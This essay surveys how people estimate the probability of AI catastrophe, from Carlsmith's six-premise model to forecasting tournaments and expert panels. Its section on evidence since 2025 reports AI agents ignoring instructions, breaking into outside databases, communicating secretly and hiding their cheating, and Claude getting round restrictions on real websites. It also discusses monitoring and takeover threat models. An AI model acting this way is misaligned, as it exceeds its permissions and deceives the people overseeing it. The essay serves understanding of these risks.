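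Karnofsky has argued against relying solely on a properly adjusted estimate to decide what to do. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that people should be more hesitant to act when they are less sure of the reasoning behind a probability, even after they have adjusted it for that doubt. A strict believer in expected value would say that this counts the doubt twice. But people rarely include every doubt in their estimates, and someone with weak reasons often has more to gain by waiting to learn more.

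### What Karnofsky did next

Karnofsky later moved away from his scepticism. His early doubts were partly about MIRI itself. He considered its approach to building a "friendly" AI unnecessarily dangerous, so he thought giving it more money might do harm. By 2013, according to a comment by Beckstead on Kaas's reply, reducing global catastrophic risks was a priority of GiveWell Labs, which looked into causes with less direct evidence. Karnofsky later became a managing director of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. By August 2025, according to Clearer Thinking's *The most important century* (2025), he was working at Anthropic on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for managing the risks of more capable models, and on other preparations for highly advanced AI.

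He could have made this change without giving up the 2011 argument, which allows better evidence to overcome a sceptical prior. Working on a danger also doesn't show how likely someone thinks it is. Amodei's path was at least as surprising, since in comments on the 2011 post he named asteroids and nuclear war as the main existential risks he took seriously, and doubted that he would ever have to choose in practice between a charity that reduced such risks and one that fought poverty.

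## How people arrive at a probability of AI catastrophe

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report from Open Philanthropy, is one of the fullest public attempts to turn arguments about AI into a probability. Carlsmith estimated the probability, by 2070, of a single kind of disaster, in which AI systems with the wrong goals permanently take power away from humans.

### Six premises and a product

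Carlsmith considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, political strategy or hacking. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they would gain from having power over people. He split the case for a catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
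|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
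| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third and fifth premises lower the result most. Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. He was much less sure that it would be hard to build one that behaved well in the situations it actually met, since ordinary testing should expose many problems and companies have reasons not to release a product they can't trust. On the fifth premise, he noted that a trillion dollars in damage equals the damage from about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less than the end of human control. Smaller disasters might also frighten governments into acting.

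He rounded the product to 5% and said he would add a percentage point or two for disasters that didn't fit all six premises. He also warned readers not to rely on this estimate. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate was now above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the separate premises.

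Small changes to the premises can produce a revision of that size. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises and five to the last gives 12.7%. Subtracting ten points from all six gives 1.6%. Few people could credibly claim that their estimates for such premises are accurate to within ten points, and errors in the same direction compound when the probabilities are multiplied.

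### Whether the steps bias the answer

Carlsmith knew that some people distrust this method altogether. Yudkowsky calls the problem the "multiple stage fallacy", and a favourite example is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast in August 2015 that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to survive and gave him roughly even odds at each. But anyone who had watched Trump survive four stages would have learned that he was a stronger candidate than they thought, and should have given him better than even odds at the fifth. The example shows how hard it is to imagine properly that the earlier steps have already come true, though Trump's win doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because things with a 2% chance do happen.

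The estimate can go wrong in two other ways. People are reluctant to give a probability as high as 98%, so each extra step tends to lower the answer even if it adds no real obstacle. The conclusion can also be true even if a premise is false. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive.

Nate Soares has argued that the method is biased for these reasons, and that the list should instead contain the steps needed for survival, because *survival* is what requires many things to go right. In an invented example, researchers must learn to control superintelligence, the leading company must use what they learn, its competitors must do the same, and governments must stop everyone else. If each step has an 80% chance of success given that the earlier ones succeed, humanity has a 41% chance of surviving and the risk is 59%, even though each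 step looks fairly hopeful. So an outcome tends to look unlikely when a writer presents it as a long chain of steps.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere thinks people in his circle accept this reply too quickly. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, he says a decomposition like Carlsmith's may produce a low number because the method is biased, or because catastrophe really does require several separate things to happen. He gives some probability to each explanation but leans towards the second. An AI system could cause a great disaster without going on to kill everyone.

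Although he complained about long chains of reasoning, his own estimate is not especially low. He put the first premise at about 40% and doom at about 10%. If the doom he has in mind comes from systems of the kind Carlsmith described, his figures imply a 25% chance of doom once such systems are possible, about three times the 8% implied by Carlsmith's original figures.

Counting steps can't settle this disagreement, so it is more useful to ask what happens when a particular step fails. If AI systems are easy to align, most of the danger Carlsmith described goes away, so it is correct to multiply by the chance that they are hard to align. Carlsmith said he would be a lot less worried if he learned that any one of his premises was false. In some other lists, a failed step only leads to a different disaster.

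### How the same answers give 1.6% and 10%

Alex Bates, a health economist, used Carlsmith's steps to argue that the usual estimates were too high. His essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if advanced AI was built and offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimate. Bates looked for models that gave each step a probability and found only Carlsmith's, along with ten reviews that put different numbers into it. He then used an adapted version of the steps to survey 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert.

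Multiplying the averaged answers gave 18.7%. But Bates thought averaging first hid how much people disagreed. He had a computer pick one person's answer to the first question at random, another's to the second and so on, multiply them, and repeat this 5,000 times. The method comes from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why nobody has seen any aliens. About half of the results were below 3%, and Bates's headline estimate was 1.6%.

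Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and someone can't decide whether each step has a probability of 10% or 90%.

| Steps at 90% | Chance of this case | Risk in this case | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 in 8 | 72.9% | 9.1 points |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 8.1% | 3.0 points |
| One | 3 in 8 | 0.9% | 0.3 points |
| None | 1 in 8 | 0.1% | 0.01 points |

The mean risk is 12.5%, but in half of the cases the risk is below 1%. The risk is the product of the steps' probabilities, so one low probability makes it low, however high the others are. Most of the mean comes from the few cases in which every step is likely.

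The same thing happened in Bates's simulation. The median, which has half the worlds on either side of it, was just under 3%. The ordinary mean was just under 10%, because about one world in twenty had a risk of 50% or more. The 1.6% was neither of these. It was a geometric mean of the odds, which averages their logarithms, so a world with odds of one in 10,000 pulls the result down a long way. (Bates averaged the survey answers in this way too, and since most of them were above 50%, that pushed their product up to 18.7%.)

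The arithmetic mean is the right one to use for an expected value. If someone thinks there is an even chance that the risk is 3% or 33%, they should bet as if it were 18%. With 8.3 billion people alive, a risk just under 10% means an expected loss of about 800 million lives, while 1.6% means about 130 million. Bates preferred the geometric mean because it often works well for combining several people's forecasts of one event. But his simulated worlds aren't anyone's forecasts, since one of them might combine an optimist's answer to the first question with a pessimist's answer to the second.

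Bates acknowledged that this mixing matters when he called the method "incredibly brittle" to links between the answers. Suppose the person in the three-step example learns that the steps are either all at 90% or all at 10%. Each step still averages 50%, but the mean risk rises from 12.5% to 36.5%. Real steps could be linked this way, since if alignment is hard, containing a misaligned system may be hard too.

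His survey also includes a step whose failure isn't reassuring. On average, people gave a 62.5% chance that nobody would deliberately order an advanced AI to do something catastrophic for humanity. The other 37.5% is left out of the calculation because the contest asked only about AI that had escaped human control. Those worlds count as safe from uncontrolled AI, even though someone in them orders an AI to do something catastrophic.

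Bates's advice about research still holds. If the risk is probably either very low or very high, finding out which is very valuable. He thought the most informative question was whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to disempower them. The experts in his survey gave such a system a 76% chance of succeeding, compared with 57% among all respondents, and this answer accounted for nearly all of the difference between the two groups' overall estimates.

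### The case for near-certain doom

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They are nearly certain of this, but the claim is conditional. They think people can still choose not to build it, so they want an international halt.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that because developers train AI systems and don't design their goals directly, the systems end up with goals that differ from the intended ones. Evolution similarly gave humans a taste for sweet, calorie-rich food, and humans then invented calorie-free sweeteners. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence would have better uses for the world's resources than keeping people alive, that it would win any conflict, and that humanity would not get a second try. They don't claim to know how it would win,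 just as someone playing chess against a strong program can know they will lose without being able to predict its moves.

The best critical reviews accept that superintelligence could be dangerous but question the book's confidence. Clara Collier, reviewing it for the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that its argument depends on a sharp break between weak systems people can learn from and a strong one they can't, and that the book does little to defend this assumption. If AI improves gradually, people get many tries before the one that matters. William MacAskill made a related criticism and added that a system can have slightly wrong goals without wanting to kill everyone. He also thought the comparison with evolution was weak, because developers can inspect AI systems and change their training when they misbehave, which has no counterpart in evolution.

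These objections show how much certainty the book's conclusion requires, though they don't show that the danger is small. The conclusion depends on several steps of its own. Suppose there are four: the goals come out wrong, wrong goals are fatal, the AI wins, and nobody gets a second chance. If each step is 90% likely, the conclusion is about 66% likely. To reach 95%, the steps must average nearly 99%. Yudkowsky could call this another multiple stage fallacy, and he would be right that the steps are connected. But he would still need a reason to put them at 99% when informed people dispute each one. The chess player has such a reason, since programs have beaten humans many thousands of times, but there is no comparable record for superintelligence.

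Sempere thinks that estimates of 70% or 80% and above for a catastrophe within our lifetimes are probably wrong. He mentions meeting someone at an effective altruism event who did badly on a calibration test and put doom by 2070 at 96%. That estimate implies a 4% chance of survival, which should face the same questions as any other 4% estimate.

People can adjust both high and low estimates of risk for the chance that the argument behind them is wrong. Suppose two people each have an argument with a 20% chance of being wrong, and each would put the risk at 10% without that argument.

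| What the argument gives | Corrected risk | Corrected chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of one in a million | 2% | 98% |
| Risk of 99% | 81.2% | 18.8% |

The correction raises the first person's risk by a factor of about 20,000. It raises the second person's chance of survival nearly twentyfold, from 1% to 18.8%, which is a large change for anyone deciding whether there is still useful work to do. Neither estimate is still extreme, but that doesn't make 10% correct, because people can be badly calibrated in the middle of the scale too.

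### Evidence since 2025

Carlsmith wrote before ChatGPT existed, and some of his premises are now much easier to judge. Much of the new evidence on capabilities comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. It spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the company's use of its own AI in research. Outsiders can't check that figure properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind it.

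People disagree about how AI will progress from here. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points to data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that AI handles much shorter tasks in messy everyday work than benchmark trends suggest, and that the gap is growing. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but has only moderately changed his view that progress would then run away, because a shortage of computing power could still slow it.

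This dispute matters a lot for forecasts about 2027, but much less for Carlsmith's first premise, which allows until 2070. Someone who regards the first two premises as settled and keeps Carlsmith's original figures for the other four gets 9.9%, almost double his first answer, without changing their view of alignment. Faster progress might also raise the probability of the fifth premise, because it leaves people less time to notice and correct failures.

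The third premise is that it is hard to build systems that don't seek power in ways nobody intended. The evidence includes real incidents. In one involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents ignored instructions, broke into outside databases, used message boards to communicate secretly and covered up their cheating. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* gives a less alarming explanation, which is that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards, put the agents in a poorly secured test environment and set them impossible tasks, and the agents used tricks that had earned rewards in training. The essay argues that all the well-known incidents happened in settings meant to test the models' limits, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released products with reasonable safeguards.

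This is a fair warning against treating every incident as a sign of coming catastrophe. But if training rewards cheating that goes unnoticed, and rewards hiding it, then developers are producing behaviour they don't want and can't easily see, which is close to what Carlsmith's third premise describes. His argument doesn't require the agents to be conscious or to act "of their own volition". In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions outside tests, on real websites during the company's own work, usually by getting round a restriction when it should have stopped.

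METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates such cases on two scales: how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted, and how deceptive it was. An agent that exceeds its permissions is much harder to correct if it also hides what it did. No case so far has caused anywhere near the trillion dollars of damage in the fourth premise. Anthropic called the effects of its October cases minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The suspension is a small example of the correction that Carlsmith hoped would make the fifth premise false.

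The most direct outside judgement of present risk also came in October, when METR reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low, based on eight claims about the models' abilities, their goals and the monitoring that would catch them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

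The review was fairly lightweight and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Still, the reason for the low rating matters more here than the rating. A safety case with several independent layers can hold after losing one, but METR was relying mostly on a single layer, which is weakening. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that the abilities most useful for AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered a different danger, also concluded that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning line for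 AI that speeds up its own development.

So a low estimate for the models of mid-2026 is compatible with a substantial one for the next decade. The low estimate is little evidence for or against the third premise, because a model too weak to do great harm won't do it whatever its goals are.

### What researchers say when asked directly

Most people who give a probability of AI catastrophe haven't worked it out by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers just give a number. The main question, which Katja Grace and colleagues reproduce in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), is how likely the researchers think it is that future advances in AI will wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. The latest median is 10%, well below the mean, because a minority of very high answers pulls the mean up, as in Bates's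 simulation.

The 2023 survey also tried two other versions:

| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it "within the next 100 years" | 5% | 14.4% |

The second row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could cause the outcome. About half as many people answered the second version, so no individual need have contradicted themselves. But naming a particular cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Carlsmith's critics say that splitting a story into steps makes it seem too unlikely, whereas here an added detail appears to have raised people's estimates.

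The survey's 10% and Carlsmith's "above 10%" are also estimates of different risks, because the main survey question has no deadline and includes deliberate misuse, while Carlsmith asked about power-seeking systems before 2070. AI Impacts ran the latest round of its survey in December 2024, before the incidents and the METR reviews, so the answers can't reflect them.

Some specialists have more recently expressed much greater alarm. According to Forbes Australia, Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. The magazine describes such short timescales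 as outliers even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom expect the extreme risks to be a few years away.

Christiano attached no percentage to either remark, and "high" could mean 20% to one listener and 70% to another. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that humanity would somehow have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. Either number could be quoted as his p(doom), though the second is more than twice the first. His new warning does have a deadline, so it should be clear by the end of 2029 whether the takeover happened.

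## What forecasting records can and cannot show

Few predictions of AI catastrophe have a deadline as near as Christiano's three years. For most of them, people can check only how well the forecaster has predicted other things in the meantime. By that standard, the people to ask are superforecasters, who have forecast unusually accurately in tournaments, mostly on short-term questions. Specialists, however, know more about the subject. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, put both groups in one tournament.

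### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. Their forecasts ranged from the price of hydrogen to the chance of human extinction by 2100. Participants worked first alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and gave their last forecasts after reading another team's arguments.

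It is difficult to pay people for accuracy when the outcome won't be known until 2100, if ever. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already warned that ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly because feedback is so slow. For the long-run questions, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast. They also gave prizes for persuasive written explanations. Reciprocal scoring is meant to encourage accuracy because, if careful people looking for the truth reach similar estimates, the best way to predict those estimates is to look for the truth too. But people can also reach similar estimates by remembering the same well-known number. The tournament's reading material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%.

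The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gave the overall medians. Here a catastrophe means that more than 10% of the people alive die within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |

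The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. The experts disagreed even more among themselves, since the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48. All these figures are for extinction, which is narrower than what most people mean by p(doom). A world in which machines permanently ruled the survivors would not count. Some participants gave low numbers because they thought it would be hard to kill everyone in remote places.

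Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out. Some participants later complained about careless answers, and one recalled a forecaster who had estimated that fewer than 100 people would ever live in the future.

Months of argument changed hardly anyone's mind. The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower risks, but this does not by itself show that the lower numbers are more accurate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. Someone can misjudge other people's views in this way and still be right about AI.

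### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared the probabilities each group had given to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
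| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off every time. Going by the ratios between the columns, each result alone favours the experts by a factor of between two and four. If the four results were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one test than to four.

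Climate technology, by contrast, advanced more slowly than either group had forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, against forecasts of 320,000 and 600,000 respectively. The specialists had expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

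Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. However, individual forecasters did not beat two very simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and the simple rules do well on those. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no sign that it beat the trend rule.

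Correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risks were all close to zero, so accuracy did not show whose long-run estimates deserved more trust, as the organisers had hoped it would. The tournament therefore does not support the claim that the best forecasters are worried about AI, or the claim that they are unworried.

This does not show that skill doesn't matter, because a real connection between skill and views on risk could go undetected with only 38 questions. Luck accounts for a good part of anyone's score on so few questions, and there is no reason to expect it to be related to their views on extinction.

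### Being right about progress and being right about catastrophe

People who worry about AI sometimes argue that since the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, their 0.38% estimate must be too low. This argument has some merit. Some superforecasters gave low numbers because they didn't expect very powerful AI this century, and anyone who gave that reason in 2022 should be less confident in it now.

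The tournament gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In a separate set of questions, the superforecasters' median for extinction by AI was 0.225%, and it rose to 1% when they were told to assume that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. Expecting slow progress therefore lowered their estimate by a factor of about four. But 1% is still a third of what the AI experts said without that assumption. The rest of the gap reflects disagreement about what powerful AI would do once it existed, and a score on a mathematics benchmark is very weak evidence about that. Similarly, someone who correctly predicted in 1950 how much people would fly by 2000 would not have learned from this how often planes would crash.

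Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. This makes the dispute hard to settle with track records, which can distinguish two people only if they predicted different things, because the two sides largely agreed about the next few years.

(For all their disagreement about the danger, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks.)

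### The expert panel

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its questions on catastrophe went out in May and June 2026. They avoid part of the problem with the 2022 tournament by asking for separate answers depending on how fast AI develops. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people:

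| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

By 2030 it should be fairly clear which column applies. People will then know which of the experts' numbers to use, but this won't show whether those numbers are accurate.

The panel also forecast a much smaller AI-driven event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put this at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%, twice the public's 35%. So superforecasters don't generally think AI is harmless. This forecast can also be checked fairly soon, and it is more relevant than a benchmark forecast because it is about harm. Still, a good record on accidents that kill 50 people does not obviously show that someone can forecast a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, about 830 million people.

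The panel has repeatedly underestimated the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI can complete 80% of the time. In spring 2026 the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In an earlier round, described in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a coding benchmark by the end of 2030. AI reached that score soon after the survey closed.

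The same thing happened in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the Millennium Problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that leading forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5% chance of AI solving one that year, and cites that figure as an example of forecasters underestimating AI progress.

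Some forecasts about AI have been accurate or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for four of five benchmarks were right or fairly close. Forecasters badly underestimated progress only on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. In an older competition, described in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of publications.

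Forecasters disagree about how to interpret these failures. Some of the specialists Astral Codex Ten consulted think the failures may be one mistake counted many times, since almost everything in AI depends on how fast models improve. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from how often similar things have happened and adjusts a little, works badly in this field. If they are right, the same method may also be unreliable for catastrophe, where it starts from a history in which humanity has never gone extinct. That would be a reason to hold a low estimate less firmly, though it wouldn't show what the estimate should be instead.

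The superforecasters have moved closer to the experts. Over nine months in 2025 and 2026, the panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap. The two groups' median dates for human-level AI are now only three years apart.

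### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Forecasts of human extinction by 2100 can be scored only if humanity survives, because otherwise nobody will be left to score them. If it does survive, the person who put extinction at 0.38% will have given the actual outcome a probability of 99.62%, and the person who said 3% will have given it 97%. The first will have been closer, but the ratio between the two probabilities is only about 1.03, which is almost no evidence that the first person was the better forecaster.

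Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, turned this difficulty into a more general argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. It uses the two most common ways of scoring a forecast:

- **The logarithmic score** is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened.
- **The Brier score** is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not.

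Suppose two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many questions. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below a floor ε, here 1%, and so gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance. F is therefore the better forecaster. How many forecasts would we need to tell from their scores that F is better?

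1. The two differ only on questions whose true probability *p* is below ε, which is one question in 100.
2. On such a question, G's Brier score is worse by (ε − *p*)² on average. Spread over all questions, that comes to ε³/3, or about 3 × 10^-7 per question. The same calculation for the logarithmic score gives about ε²/4, or 2.5 × 10^-5.
3. Luck makes scores jump around much more than this. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so an average over *N* questions typically strays by √(0.1/*N*).
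4. F's lead becomes visible only once that number is well below the lead itself, so *N* has to grow as 1 ÷ (lead)².

Ignoring constants, the leads are ε² and ε³, so *N* is about 1/ε⁴ = 10^8 under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ = 10^12 under the Brier score. Including the constants raises these to about two billion and two trillion. Even 10^8 forecasts would take over 2,700 years at a hundred a day. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a habit of overestimating rare events is "simply empirically undetectable".

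The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that F and G answer different questions, so luck affects their scores separately. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 forecasts are enough under either score. About 1,000 of those forecasts are for events with a true probability below 1%. Around 5 of these events will happen, while G's forecasts imply 10, and F's advantage consists of that difference.

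Looking only at the rare events is an even better way to check whether G overstates small probabilities. Suppose that G gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million, and none of them happens. If 1% had been right, the chance of none happening would have been only 5%. So a few hundred well-chosen questions can expose someone who habitually says 1% when the truth is one in a million, though the overall score would take far longer to do so.

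Nobody has a set of 300 unrelated events that resemble extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point themselves, and it seems to me the stronger half of their case.

 A forecaster who is careful about earthquakes and elections may still exaggerate, or underestimate, the danger from AI.

The argument shows that inflated estimates of rare risks could go unnoticed, but not that anyone's estimate of AI risk is inflated. G's 1% is too high in the thought experiment because the true probability is given as one in a million, but nobody knows the true probability of extinction by AI. If it is 5%, a forecast of 3% is too low, and no existing track record would reveal that either.

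Narayanan and Kapoor have separate reasons for suspecting that the forecasts are inflated. One is that people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and those who fear it are more likely to join the safety community. Attendance figures for effective altruism meetups suggest that this selection affected the 2022 tournament. But people also join a field because its arguments convinced them, so the selection doesn't show whether the arguments are good.

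Narayanan and Kapoor also point to a lopsided penalty in the logarithmic score. Someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinitely bad score, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to estimate high. But forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the average of the probabilities they consider possible, which is also the right figure to use in calculating an expected value. The penalty also couldn't have had much direct effect on the tournament's extinction estimates, because the organisers rewarded those for matching other participants' forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor don't discuss why forecasts might be too low, because they think the burden of proof is on people who want restrictive policies.

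They do not object to forecasting AI progress, where similar questions recur and a good record is informative. Narayanan is one of the expert panel's co-authors.

### Longer records and machine forecasters

Superforecasters have mostly shown their skill over periods far shorter than the about 27,000 days left until 2100. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away.

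AI systems could at least supply the volume of forecasts that people can't, since a single system can answer 100,000 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters still beat a team of the ten best bots, but by a margin that could easily be due to chance. Researchers would also like to train a model with no knowledge of recent decades and have it predict them, which would test long-range forecasting without a long wait. So far, though, AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress just as people have, and no period of history they could be tested on includes a human extinction.

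The next large batch of answers from the 2022 tournament is due in 2030. On one question, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

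## What separates the persuaded from the unpersuaded

Track records can't yet show who is right about AI catastrophe, so for now each side has to rely on argument. But participants in the 2022 tournament were paid to argue for four months, and neither side changed its views much.

Karger and colleagues note that this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence impartially. Their explanation is that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when a wrong forecast won't embarrass them for decades. As support, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only about the distant future. But someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s would make the same pattern of forecasts.

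Participants offered more mundane reasons in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One doubted that slow comment threads suited such complex topics. Another often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the question by the time it came. Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. These are guesses, but researchers can test them by giving people more time, better opponents and a single subject.

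### Eight weeks on one question

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran such a test in April and May 2023, which they describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited eleven "concerned" participants, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. These were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, so permanent rule by machines would again not count.

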